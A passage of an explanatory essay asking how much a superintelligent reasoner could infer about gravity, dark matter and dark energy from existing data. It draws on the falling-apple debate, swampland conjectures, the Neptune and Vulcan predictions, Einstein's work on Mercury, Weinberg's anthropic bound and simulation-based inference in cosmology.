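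titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, published the most detailed reply. It is aimed at a stronger reading, which many commenters had adopted, in which the superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames and give relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

A video of a falling apple contains little information. A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second, so an apple released at the first frame has dropped about two centimetres by the third. Three positions are just enough to calculate one acceleration, but not to test whether it is constant. Later frames would test that, but titotal points out that they soon stop adding much, and that frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

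Nor would the apple's motion point to Newton. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, although Newton's law requires them to attract. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with no air and no other forces, each would move a little over a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, a slip that does not affect the argument.) The slightest draught would hide the effect. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the reasoner has to suppose that there is an unseen body some 25 powers of ten heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away. titotal lists rivals that need no such body:

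- the ground exerts a constant force on everything
- the camera is inside a spaceship that accelerates steadily
- objects have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground
- things simply accelerate unless something stops them.

Even a reasoner who guessed that masses attract could not establish the inverse-square law from the video. Near the ground, gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million for each metre of height, far too little for a webcam to detect.

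General relativity is even harder to detect. Its corrections to Newton's theory depend on GM/rc², where M and r are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this is about 7 parts in 10 billion. Over a fall of two centimetres, that shifts the apple by roughly 0.015 nanometres, a tenth of the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the shift is nearly 70 million times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera would not reveal the correction, because it changes the acceleration by practically the same fraction everywhere in the picture. The reasoner would measure a slightly different acceleration and have no independent value to compare it with.

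Simplicity then counts against relativity. If the theory takes 100 bits more to write than "everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate", the starting odds against it are about 10³⁰ to 1, and the fall does nothing to improve them. The observations that favoured Einstein over Newton came from astronomy, such as the extra turning of Mercury's orbit by 43 arcseconds a century. titotal ends by revealing that both of the essay's pictures, the apple and the grass, are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

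This refutes the stronger reading. It counts less against what Yudkowsky wrote, since a hypothesis can be under consideration with a very small probability. But on that weaker reading the apple hardly matters, because an ideal Solomonoff reasoner is already considering every computable theory before it sees the first frame.

### What else is in the picture

The best replies to titotal use evidence other than the apple's fall. In the discussion that accompanies *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a version of the same essay, one commenter argues that a purely Newtonian world would contain no apples or grass, because their matter depends on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics. In classical physics an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy and spiral inwards almost at once, so the existence of a solid apple is evidence about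 the laws of nature. Its colours, shadows and water droplets are evidence about light. A theory of light might then lead to special relativity, the theory of space and time that Einstein published ten years before he completed general relativity.

In the last step of the argument, another commenter says that a reasoner who had arrived at quantum theory and special relativity would find Einstein's gravity a more natural hypothesis than Newton's. Newton's law contradicts special relativity because it has gravity act instantly at any distance. In the quantum theory of forces, particles carry each force, and the carrier's *spin*, its built-in angular momentum, largely determines how the force behaves. A carrier of spin 1 makes like charges repel, as in electricity. A carrier of spin 0 can make everything attract, but in the simplest such theory gravity does not bend light. A massless carrier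 of spin 2 makes all forms of energy attract, including light and the energy of gravity itself, and physicists have shown that at low energies such a theory must take the form of general relativity.

Relativity may not be so complicated, either. The same commenter notes that Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and that a short equation can need a long program to solve it, so how hard a theory is to simulate is a poor measure of its simplicity. titotal replies that the symbols in that line expand into much longer expressions. Each is right for some choice of language, and Solomonoff's formula does not determine which language to use.

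In the chain of reasoning from apple to relativity, the first steps are the weakest and the last are the strongest. A webcam records only the total red, green and blue light at each pixel, and titotal argues that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from those three numbers. The reasoner must also work out that there is a camera, a planet and a light source. The *bridge rules* that connect the laws to the pixels in this way may take far more bits to describe than the laws. One commenter suspects that an ideal reasoner would therefore prefer laws more complicated than Newton's but easier to connect to the picture.

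A small contest in 2022 gives some idea of what people can do. The organiser published an unexplained file, supposedly an alien message, and challenged readers to find the program that had produced it. *alien message contest solution* reports that the solvers needed two days of the two weeks allowed. The organiser counted this in favour of intelligence but found the puzzle too easy. This was partly because the file contained the program's entire run, whereas real measurements sample a small part of a much larger system. The program in a follow-up, *Challenge*, was about as short, but the organiser expected nobody to find it. A short program can be nearly impossible to recover if it scrambles its output as a cipher does.

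A reasoner studying dark matter and dark energy has much more data than one with three frames of video, including spectra, planetary orbits and the results of particle experiments. titotal accepts that an AI could have found the known laws far faster than people did from the same information. The remaining question is whether applying simplicity and consistency to all of this data can identify what dark matter and dark energy are.

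### Consistency and the swampland

Consistency is evidence in the ordinary Bayesian sense. A proof that a theory contradicts itself reduces that theory's probability to zero and raises the combined probability of the remaining theories by the same amount. How much this narrows the question depends on how many theories remain.

Consistency leaves very few possible theories of gravity. David Lovelock proved in 1971 that, in four dimensions, Einstein's equations with a cosmological constant are the only equations for the curvature of spacetime that meet some basic requirements, including local conservation of energy and momentum and no derivatives higher than the second. But the theorem allows the constant to have any value, including zero. Consistency constrains theories of dark matter even less. A theorist can add a particle with none of the known charges to the standard theory of particle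 physics, at almost any mass, without a contradiction, so we cannot identify dark matter by consistency alone.

Some string theorists hope that quantum gravity will be more restrictive. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and requires extra dimensions of space, which can be curled up in an enormous number of ways. Each way gives different physics at ordinary energies. String theorists call the theories that can arise this way the *landscape*, and those that look consistent but conflict with quantum gravity the *swampland*. They have proposed *swampland conjectures* about where the boundary between the two lies.

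One of these concerns dark energy directly. Let V be the potential energy of the scalar fields that fill space. The *de Sitter conjecture*, named after a universe that contains only a positive cosmological constant, requires that wherever V is positive, either

M |∇V| / V ≥ c

or the potential curves downwards steeply enough in some direction. Here ∇V is the slope, M is the Planck mass (the natural mass scale of quantum gravity), and c is a positive number of order one. A stable cosmological constant corresponds to a valley with a positive floor. The slope there is zero and the potential curves upwards, so it fails both conditions. If the conjecture is true, dark energy has to change with time, and Lambda-CDM is wrong.

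Anchordoqui and Lüst (2026), in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal*, review the case for this conjecture. Part of the motivation is that, in their judgement, nobody has fully succeeded in constructing a stable universe with positive vacuum energy in string theory, despite repeated attempts. There is also a derivation from another conjecture, the *distance conjecture*, which holds that a whole series of particles becomes exponentially lighter when a scalar field moves a long way. More kinds of light particle mean more entropy, a measure of the number of possible microscopic arrangements. But the maximum entropy inside the horizon of an accelerating universe is proportional to the horizon's area, so as the number of light particles grows, the horizon must eventually grow too. A larger horizon means slower expansion, and so a smaller V. The potential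 therefore has to slope downwards.

The derivation is much weaker than a proof. It holds only where strings interact weakly, which is where theorists can calculate, and nobody knows whether our universe is in that regime. It also needs V to stay close to the limit set by the entropy, because if V is well below the limit, the limit can fall without V falling. The same conjecture conflicts with the simplest models of inflation, the rapid expansion that many cosmologists think happened in the universe's first moments. No experiment has confirmed string theory itself.

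Suppose a physicist gives a stable cosmological constant a probability of 90% before considering the conjecture. If she thinks string theory has a 50% chance of being correct, and the conjecture a 70% chance of following from it, her probability for the constant falls to about 59%. A colleague who also starts at 90% but gives string theory only a 5% chance ends up at about 87%, so the two disagree more after considering the argument than before.

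String theorists proposed the conjecture in 2018, six years before DESI's first hints that dark energy is changing. If those hints hold up, they will be some evidence for the conjecture, though many other theories also allow dark energy to change. Observations consistent with constant dark energy would count against the conjecture but not clearly refute it, because "of order one" is vague.

At their best, consistency arguments can lead to a testable prediction. A related conjecture ties a very small cosmological constant to a series of very light particles. Anchordoqui and Lüst describe how this could point to a single extra dimension, the *dark dimension*, a few to tens of micrometres across. Gravity would spread into it but the known particles would not. Its size would explain why the density of dark energy is so small, and gravitons moving in it, or tiny black holes, could be the dark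 matter. The argument assumes that the conjecture, made for negative vacuum energy, also holds for positive vacuum energy. Physicists can test the result in the laboratory, since gravity would depart from the inverse-square law at distances comparable to the size of the dimension. Experiments have confirmed the law down to about 30 or 40 micrometres, so the decisive test requires new measurements at shorter distances.

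### The no-alternatives argument

In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid observed that many string theorists trusted their theory without any direct empirical test, and he tried to work out what could justify this. One of the reasons he gave is the *no-alternatives argument*: if capable people have searched hard for other theories that solve the same problem and found none, there are probably few to find, which makes the existing theory more likely to be true.

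Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger later gave a Bayesian proof of the argument in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). The proof assumes that when fewer alternatives exist, a search for them is more likely to fail and the theory is more likely to be true. It also assumes that the failure bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives, that the difficulty of the problem does not depend on that number, and that the number is uncertain at the outset. Under these conditions a failed search always raises the theory's probability, but the proof does not establish by how much.

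How much a failed search for rival theories supports a theory depends on how good the search was. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a theory has no rivals, and that it has a 90% chance of being true if it has none and a 10% chance if it has some. Its overall probability is then 34%. People look for rivals and find none. If the problem is so hard that they would miss existing rivals 60% of the time, the theory's probability rises to 43%. If they would miss them 95% of the time, it rises only to 35%. A much more capable searcher, who would miss them just 5% of the time, would raise it to 82%. In this example, greater intelligence can produce stronger evidence from the same data, so the argument from failing to find rivals deserves more weight in a debate about AI than physicists usually give it.

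In a 2014 *Nature* article, *Defend the Integrity of Physics*, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected that physicists may simply not have found the alternatives yet, and that the premise that nature needs a single theory of all forces may be wrong. They also pointed to elegant theories that observation had refuted, including the steady-state universe. In their view, a theory is not science if no possible evidence could lead its supporters to abandon it.

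Dawid's argument is meant to show how far physicists may trust a theory before experiments test it. Dawid accepts that the argument needs support from a record of theories that won trust in this way and later passed their tests. The Bayesian version already includes Ellis and Silk's first objection, as the chance that a search misses existing rivals. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance for a problem like quantum gravity.

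The argument doesn't apply to the identity of dark matter, because theorists already have dozens of rival candidates. It doesn't apply to dark energy either, because the models that Wolf and Read describe are too numerous and too alike. A more powerful reasoner would probably add to both lists before shortening them. The argument is stronger for the existence of dark matter, since decades of work have produced no theory of modified gravity that matches all the evidence.

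### What a ranking is worth

Simplicity and consistency can rank theories using existing data, but the ranking's value depends on whether the prior behind it suits the actual world. Dark energy shows how sensitive the ranking can be to that prior. Describing dark energy with w0 and wa takes two more parameters than a cosmological constant does. At its best fit, the evolving model of Petri and colleagues makes the data about 1,400 times as likely as Lambda-CDM does, which is 10.5 bits of evidence. The evolving model comes out slightly ahead if the penalty for each extra parameter is five bits, but the cosmological constant leads by about 12 to 1 if the penalty is seven. The right penalty depends on how wide a range of values seemed reasonable beforehand, and informed people differ about that. Anchordoqui and Lüst note that some Bayesian analyses of the DESI results find a weaker preference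 for evolving dark energy, or none.

A more capable reasoner could calculate penalties for complexity consistently and expose indefensible priors, but it could not show by calculation alone that theories with fewer free parameters are more likely to be true. In 1990, a cosmologist who ranked models of the universe by simplicity could well have put one without dark energy first.

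## How often has theory been right ahead of observation?

In the early 1840s astronomers had a problem much like dark matter. Uranus kept straying from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity, even after they had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, and nothing they could see explained why. They had more than a century of recorded positions to work with, because astronomers had recorded the planet 17 times, mistaking it for a star, before William Herschel discovered it in 1781 (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*).

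Astronomers had several possible explanations for the errors in Uranus's predicted position. Perhaps the old observations were careless, or a comet had knocked Uranus off course, or a thin medium was slowing it down, or it had a massive moon. None of these fitted the record. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, never doubted Newton's law. He used the errors to calculate where such a planet would be, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September 1846. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked the sky against a new star chart and found Neptune about one degree from the predicted spot.

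The predicted orbit was much less accurate than the predicted position. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) compares Neptune with the figures calculated by Le Verrier and by John Couch Adams, an English mathematician who had made a similar calculation.

| | Le Verrier | J. C. Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36 | 37 | 30 |
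| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

A heavy planet far away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one nearby, so the data showed the direction of the pull much better than the planet's mass or distance. Le Verrier took his starting distance of 38 astronomical units from Bode's rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets that had fit Uranus but turned out not to fit Neptune.

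### The same method applied to Mercury

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The *perihelion* of its orbit, the point closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 he again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet that became known as Vulcan. The idea was reasonable. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a planet of about three Earth masses, circling the Sun every three days, would have caused the extra motion, and such planets are common around other stars.

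Some astronomers reported seeing Vulcan. According to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), Le Verrier admitted that the object in one report was too small to explain the anomaly, but he continued to believe in the planet. Eclipse expeditions were still looking for it in 1908. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds.

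*Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) gives rough estimates of how strongly the evidence favoured relativity over Vulcan. Relativity predicts only one value for the anomaly, 43 arcseconds. A planet of unknown mass could have caused a wide range of values, so the Vulcan theory gives each of them a low probability. Costa estimates that the observed value is about 400 times as likely under relativity as under the Vulcan theory. Including the decades of failed searches raises the ratio to about 6 × 10¹⁷. These ratios depend on assumed inputs, including that astronomers had measured the anomaly to within half an arcsecond. Using the value accepted in 1915, 45 ± 5 arcseconds, lowers them to about 40 and 1.5 billion. With either measurement, the failed searches are much stronger evidence against Vulcan than the match with relativity is.

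Neptune is the only planet in the solar system that anyone has found from its effect on other bodies. Batygin and colleagues list many other attempts. Between 1848 and 1884, three astronomers each proposed a planet beyond Neptune, and a fourth proposed two. W. H. Pickering predicted seven between 1909 and 1932. Percival Lowell predicted a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses, and the search for it turned up Pluto, which has about 1/3,200 of that mass. The anomalies behind Planet X were not real, and they disappeared when astronomers corrected Neptune's mass by 0.5% after Voyager 2 flew past it. Including Vulcan, that makes 14 predicted planets that nobody has found.

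Cirelli, Strumia and Zupan (2024), in another review called *Dark Matter*, ask whether dark matter is another Neptune or another Vulcan. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) suggests that cosmology may contain one of each: dark matter may be unseen matter, as Neptune was, and dark energy may be a sign that the law of gravity needs changing, as Mercury's orbit was. The evidence for dark matter is already much better than the evidence for Vulcan ever was, because dark matter explains several independent kinds of observation and Vulcan explained only one number. But dark matter has so far been detected only through its gravity, whereas Galle saw Neptune by its light. In 1859 Le Verrier, though a brilliant astronomer, could not tell from the orbits alone that the method that had worked for Uranus would fail for Mercury.

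### Einstein's speed

General relativity is the favourite example of people who think a good reasoner needs very little data. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein had almost no data to go on except Mercury's orbit, and used that only to check the finished theory. In his account, Einstein worked out what the known laws of physics had in common and wrote down the simplest law of gravity with the same character. Yudkowsky still counts this as learning from evidence, with the other laws as the evidence. He imagines another Earth where physicists add one correction after another to Newton's theory, for Mercury, for starlight and for clocks in aeroplanes, until someone unifies them. People there would insist nobody could have found the theory from Mercury alone.

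Einstein developed general relativity using data that everyone had. Newton's law of gravity was nearly right for all the planets, so any new theory had to reduce to it when gravity is weak. Objects of different mass and material fall at the same rate, which suggested that gravity might be a property of spacetime. Special relativity, which grew out of the laws of electricity and magnetism, ruled out a force that acts instantly at a distance. *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019) adds to these constraints the conservation of energy and momentum and an analogy with electromagnetism. It reports that historians now consider such physical requirements at least as important to the discovery as Einstein's more famous principles.

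But the essay is wrong that Einstein made no mistakes that needed further evidence to correct. He had hoped to explain Mercury's perihelion motion since 1907. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes about 50 pages of calculations, most from June 1913, in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested an early version of the theory. They first got 1,821 arcseconds per century because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The theory's correct prediction was 18, less than half of what they needed. Einstein did not publish the result and kept the theory for two more years.

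In November 1915 he replaced the equations. The new ones make the perihelion advance in each orbit by

Δφ = 6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²],

where M is the Sun's mass, a the orbit's average radius, e its eccentricity and c the speed of light. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond, and 415 orbits in a century add up to 43. Einstein later listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for giving up the earlier theory, along with a mistake about rotation that seems to have mattered more. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point, that Mercury helped to steer Einstein back to the right path. Without observations, he would also have had more trouble with a rival. Gunnar Nordström's theory of 1913 was simpler and agreed with special relativity, but it gave the wrong motion for Mercury and no bending of light.

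Even so, the history gives the strong claim some support. James Clerk Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism, Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces and Le Verrier's report on Mercury were all in print by 1870. A much better reasoner might have put them together more than 40 years before Einstein did.

### How old data can support a new theory

Mercury's anomaly was more than half a century old when Einstein explained it. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that, according to Bayes' rule, data this old should not support a new theory at all. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, sets out the argument. For a theory T and evidence E,

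P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

Physicists in 1915 were already certain of E, so P(E) = 1. P(E | T) is then also 1, and the formula reduces to P(T | E) = P(T), which means E does not change the probability of T. Yet physicists did count Mercury's orbit in Einstein's favour, and it is hard to believe they were wrong to do so.

One reply is that Glymour put the wrong numbers into the formula. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that we should ask, as Costa does, how probable Mercury's motion is under each of the competing theories, rather than how sure people already were that it happened. This means imagining what someone who had never heard of the anomaly would expect. Bas van Fraassen replies that physicists did learn something new in 1915, namely that Einstein's theory implies the motion they already knew about. Weinstein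 finds this reply more reasonable but thinks the problem persists.

Van Fraassen's reply can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a physicist gives a new theory of gravity a 5% chance of being true before anyone has calculated its implications for Mercury. If the theory is true, the calculation has a 95% chance of matching the observations. If it is false, the calculation has a 2% chance of matching by luck. A match raises the theory's probability to 71%. But suppose the theorist had quietly tried 50 theories and published one that matched. Luck would then produce at least one match about 64% of the time, so the probability would rise only to 7%. For this reason, a physicist writing in Science 2.0 wants to know how many candidates an AI laboratory tried before it announced a theory that fits known data, and whether the answer was in the model's training data. Einstein had tried very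 few, and his final theory had no number he could have adjusted to get Mercury's 43 arcseconds per century.

The problem of old evidence exists because people have to invent their theories. An ideal reasoner would not have this problem because it considers every hypothesis from the start. *Logical Induction* (2016) points out that such a reasoner would learn everything it could from each observation immediately. Mercury's orbit was evidence for general relativity for decades before anyone had thought of the theory, and recorded data may contain evidence of the same kind about dark matter.

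### The eclipse of 1919

A prediction convinced most people of general relativity. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.875 arcseconds, the same value Newton's theory gives for a particle moving at the speed of light. Astronomers travelled to the Crimea to test this during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out, Russia sent some of them home and interned others, and the weather was bad anyway (Will 2014, *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*). The failed test was lucky for Einstein, because his full theory of 1915 doubled the prediction to 1.75 arcseconds.

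In 1919 two British teams photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun. Arthur Eddington's team, on the island of Principe, got only two usable plates because of clouds, and these gave a deflection of 1.60 ± 0.31 arcseconds. The other team, at Sobral in Brazil, got 1.98 ± 0.12 from its better telescope. This exceeds the Newtonian value by about nine times the stated error and Einstein's value by about twice the stated error. The Sobral team set aside the plates from a second telescope, whose focus had shifted. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) explains that those plates gave either 0.93 or 1.52, depending on what had distorted the images.

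A 1979 reanalysis does not support the common criticism, repeated in *Einstein's Speed*, that the measurement was too imprecise and favoured Einstein by luck. Astronomers at Greenwich measured the Sobral plates again and got practically the same result from the good telescope, with a smaller error, and 1.55 ± 0.34 from the bad one. Radio telescope and spacecraft observations have since confirmed the prediction to within hundredths or thousandths of a percent.

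### Two particles predicted from equations

In 1928 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote an equation for the electron that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity. It explained the electron's spin and fine details of the light from hydrogen, which physicists had already measured. It also had unwanted solutions with negative energy. In special relativity a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m satisfy E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, so E can be the positive or negative square root, and Dirac's equation needed both. Dirac first tried to identify the extra solutions with the proton. Others objected that the new particle must have the same mass as the electron, and in 1931 he predicted an "anti-electron" with a positive charge.

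Carl Anderson found the positron in 1932 in photographs of cosmic rays, though he had not set out to test Dirac's idea. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie had already photographed such tracks but mistook them for electrons moving in the opposite direction. Someone who trusted Dirac's equation might have found the particle in those earlier photographs.

The Higgs boson took much longer to find. By 1964 physicists knew that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, has a very short range, so the particles that carry it should be heavy. But the kind of theory that worked well for electromagnetism seemed to require carriers with no mass. Peter Higgs and several others showed that a field filling all of space could give the carriers mass, and Higgs pointed out that such a field should have its own particle. The theory did not predict how heavy this particle would be.

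Theorists later found that without a Higgs boson, or something else with the same effect, some collisions between force carriers would have probabilities above 100% at energies of around a trillion electronvolts. They could therefore be confident that a powerful enough collider would reveal something new, but not that it would be a Higgs boson, because several rival theories didn't include one. Physicists found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012, 48 years after it was predicted.

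Einstein, Dirac and Higgs all started from a conflict between ideas that experiments already supported. Very few theories can resolve a conflict like that, so the three physicists could make a lot of progress by looking for a consistent one. The search for a quantum theory of gravity is similar. Dark matter is more like the unexplained motion of Uranus, because requiring a theory to be consistent still leaves many candidates.

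### The attempts that failed

Yudkowsky warns in *Einstein's Speed* that history remembers the scientists who reached the truth first, often on the least evidence, and forgets the others who tried. He does not think luck explains Einstein's success, because Einstein was right several times when wrong theories vastly outnumbered right ones. A commenter asks what percentage of the scientists who used Einstein's method were right. Nobody has counted, but Einstein spent about 30 years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism without finding one.

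Johannes Kepler thought in 1596 that he had explained why there were exactly six planets. There are only five regular solids, such as the cube, and nesting them with a sphere inside and outside each one gives six spheres, one for each planet. A cube between the spheres of Saturn and Jupiter makes Saturn's √3, or about 1.73, times as large as Jupiter's, while the true ratio of their distances is about 1.83. The other ratios also came out roughly right once Kepler had given the spheres some thickness. The later discovery of Uranus showed that his explanation was wrong, because a seventh planet would require a sixth regular solid, which doesn't exist.

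In 1929, Eddington tried to derive by pure thought the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. He argued that it must be 1/136, because a symmetric 16-by-16 table has 136 independent entries. When measurements pointed to about 1/137, he found a reason to add one to the 136. The modern value is close to 1/137.036, so its reciprocal is not a whole number.

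Better reasoning might have prevented these two mistakes. Kepler and Eddington were each explaining numbers they already knew, and they could choose from so many patterns that a rough match meant little. It is harder to find a mistake in the simplest *grand unified theory*, which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 to combine the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces into one. The theory was consistent, and it explained why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly. It also predicted that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10³¹ years. A thousand tonnes of water contains roughly 3 × 10³² protons, so about 30 of them should decay each year. Physicists built huge underground tanks of water and watched for the flashes of light that these decays would produce. They have seen none, and the lifetime for the decay that should be most common under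 the theory must be longer than 10³⁴ years.

Supersymmetry is a more recent disappointment. It gives every known particle a heavier partner, and the partners' effects would cancel large quantum corrections that would otherwise make the Higgs boson far too heavy. For this to work without fine-tuning, the partners should not be much heavier than the Higgs boson. The lightest of them could also be dark matter. Many theorists therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to find them soon after it started. It has found none, and in the simplest models it has ruled out some of them at masses up to about two trillion electronvolts. Supersymmetry could still be true with heavier partners, but then it would no longer explain the Higgs boson's mass without fine-tuning.

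Both theories fitted everything known when physicists proposed them, and it is not obvious that more intelligence would have shown they were wrong. A better reasoner might have been less confident or thought of more rival theories, but would still have needed observations of the water and results from the collider to test them.

### Weinberg's bound on the cosmological constant

Before 1998, the particle physicist Steven Weinberg came closest to predicting dark energy by argument, in a 1987 paper. Rough estimates from quantum theory make the energy of empty space about 10^120 times larger than observations allow. Most physicists assumed that some unknown principle made this energy exactly zero. Weinberg instead supposed that it varies between parts of a much larger universe, and asked which values anyone could observe.

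A large cosmological constant would have pushed matter apart before gravity could gather it into galaxies, and without galaxies there would presumably be nobody to measure the constant. Vilenkin reconstructs the calculation in *Anthropic predictions*. Astronomers had seen galaxies from a time when the universe was 5.5 times smaller than now, and matter was therefore 5.5³, or about 170, times denser. Those galaxies would not exist if the energy density of empty space had been much greater than the density of matter at that time. Weinberg's more careful analysis set the limit at about 500 times the present density of matter. He expected the actual value to be perhaps 10 to 100 times the density of matter, because nothing in the argument favours a value far below the limit.

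The supernova observations of 1998 gave a dark energy density about 2.3 times that of matter. The argument used little more than the existence of galaxies, so it is impressive that it came this close after quantum theory had missed by 120 powers of ten. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* notes that there was little direct evidence about the constant's value in 1987.

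The success was only partial, however. In *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant*, Weinberg warned that galaxy counts might already rule out values near the limit, in which case this kind of argument would not explain why the constant is so small. Ten years later, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg accepted that observations had ruled out values as high as Weinberg had first suggested. They argued that he should have considered when typical galaxies formed, not the earliest ones. They calculated that a value of up to three times the density of matter was reasonably likely. They published this result before the supernova discovery, but they already knew of several hints that the constant was in that range.

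The argument also depends on which other quantities can vary. In the same calculation, the likely value grows with the cube of the size of the density variations in the early universe. *Naturalness* (2022) points out that those variations could be at least ten times larger without preventing life, which would raise the likely value about a thousandfold.

*Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* objects that the limit follows from the fact that galaxies exist, whether or not there are other regions or other observers. Only the step from the limit to a likely value requires them, and the calculations for that step give a probability of just 5% or 12% for a constant as small as ours. The paper also describes a rival prediction by the physicist Rafael Sorkin, who got the right order of magnitude from the idea that spacetime consists of discrete points. In his theory, the constant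 is a random fluctuation whose size depends on the number of points. Weinberg and Sorkin both came close to the observed value, but they disagree completely about why empty space has any energy.

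## How much can better analysis still find in existing data?

The Joliot-Curies photographed the positron before Anderson did, but did not recognise it. Radio astronomers similarly overlooked a *fast radio burst*, a flash from a distant galaxy that lasts a few thousandths of a second. The Parkes telescope in Australia recorded it in 2001 during a search for pulsars, but nobody noticed it until 2007, when Duncan Lorimer and colleagues searched the recordings for single pulses. The flash had been bright enough to overload the detector. Its low frequencies arrived later than its high ones, as happens when radio waves cross thin ionised gas, and the delay was much too long for the gas in our own galaxy to explain.

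The old recording contained the discovery, but it couldn't settle what the flash was. Lorimer's team watched the same patch of sky for another 90 hours and saw nothing. Doubts grew when the telescope picked up somewhat similar signals that turned out to come from a microwave oven at the observatory. Most astronomers accepted the bursts as real only after 2013, when a newer survey had recorded four more, and it took until 2017 to trace one to its home galaxy. (The odd event that LUX-ZEPLIN announced in 2026 also came from re-examining recorded data.)

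Cosmologists who reanalyse old maps usually want a more precise value for a number such as the density of matter. The gain in precision measures how much information earlier analyses missed.

### What the standard summaries leave out

A map of the sky is too large to compare with a theory point by point, so cosmologists reduce it to a summary. The usual one is the *two-point correlation function*. For each distance, it gives how much more often two galaxies lie that far apart than they would if they were placed at random. The *power spectrum* contains the same information, sorted by the size of the pattern. Jeffrey, Whiteway and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, worked with maps of about ten million numbers, which power spectra reduce to about a thousand.

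This loses nothing if the map is *Gaussian*, meaning roughly that its waves have independent, random heights and positions. The young universe was very nearly Gaussian, so the power spectrum works well for the microwave background. Since then, gravity has pulled matter into clumps and filaments, where waves of different lengths line up. Randomly shifting all the waves in a map of this matter destroys every filament but leaves the power spectrum unchanged. By the data-processing inequality, no analysis of the power spectrum alone can recover the information it leaves out.

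Nikolac, Schmidt and Tucci (2026), in *Field-level vs summaries*, used artificial maps to measure how much information is lost when a map is reduced to summary statistics. They started with a Gaussian map and added a multiple of its square. When the multiple was zero, the standard summaries did as well as the full map, but they fell further behind as it grew. Correlations among up to six points recovered most of the lost information, but not all. The summaries fell furthest behind on the maps with the least noise, so they may miss more of the information in data from better telescopes.

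### Learning from simulated universes

Nobody can write down a formula for the likelihood of a map full of filaments. *Simulation-based inference* replaces the formula with examples:

1. Researchers choose many sets of values for the cosmological parameters, and a computer simulates a universe for each. They add the defects of the real survey, such as gaps, noise and errors in distance.
2. They train a neural network to turn each simulated map into a few numbers that reveal as much as possible about the parameters behind it.
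3. They train a second network to estimate how probable those few numbers are for any choice of parameters. This is the missing likelihood. (Some teams train the network to give the posterior directly.)
4. They put the real map through both networks and apply Bayes' rule.

Before the last step, the researchers test the method on held-back simulations. A range that should contain the true value 68% of the time has to do so in about 68% of the tests. A poor first network makes the answer less precise but not wrong, because the network treats simulated and real maps in the same way. The answer can be wrong if the simulations differ from the real universe.

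*SIMBIG* (Hahn, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the positions of 109,636 real galaxies, from about a tenth of the volume of a survey called BOSS, using 20,000 simulated catalogues. The team tried two summaries of the data, one from a neural network and one called the *bispectrum*, which extends the power spectrum from pairs of galaxies to triangles. Taking the better result for each of five parameters, they got errors 1.2 to 2.3 times smaller than those of a standard power spectrum analysis. For S8, which measures how clumpy matter is, the error roughly halved. Errors normally shrink with the square root of the volume, so the standard method would have needed about four times the volume to match this. Part of the gain came from small scales, where the approximations in the standard theory break down. The bispectrum, a much older idea, did better than the neural network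 on four of the five parameters.

The Dark Energy Survey measured the shapes of 100 million galaxies in its first three years, and astronomers used gravitational lensing to map the matter in front of them. Jeffrey and colleagues simulated 791 universes and cut each into four, which gave them over 3,000 mock surveys. They judged the results by a *figure of merit*, which is one divided by the area of the region that contains the likely values of two parameters. Adding a neural network to the power spectrum multiplied the figure of merit by 2.26 for matter density and S8, and by 2.48 for dark energy's density and its w.

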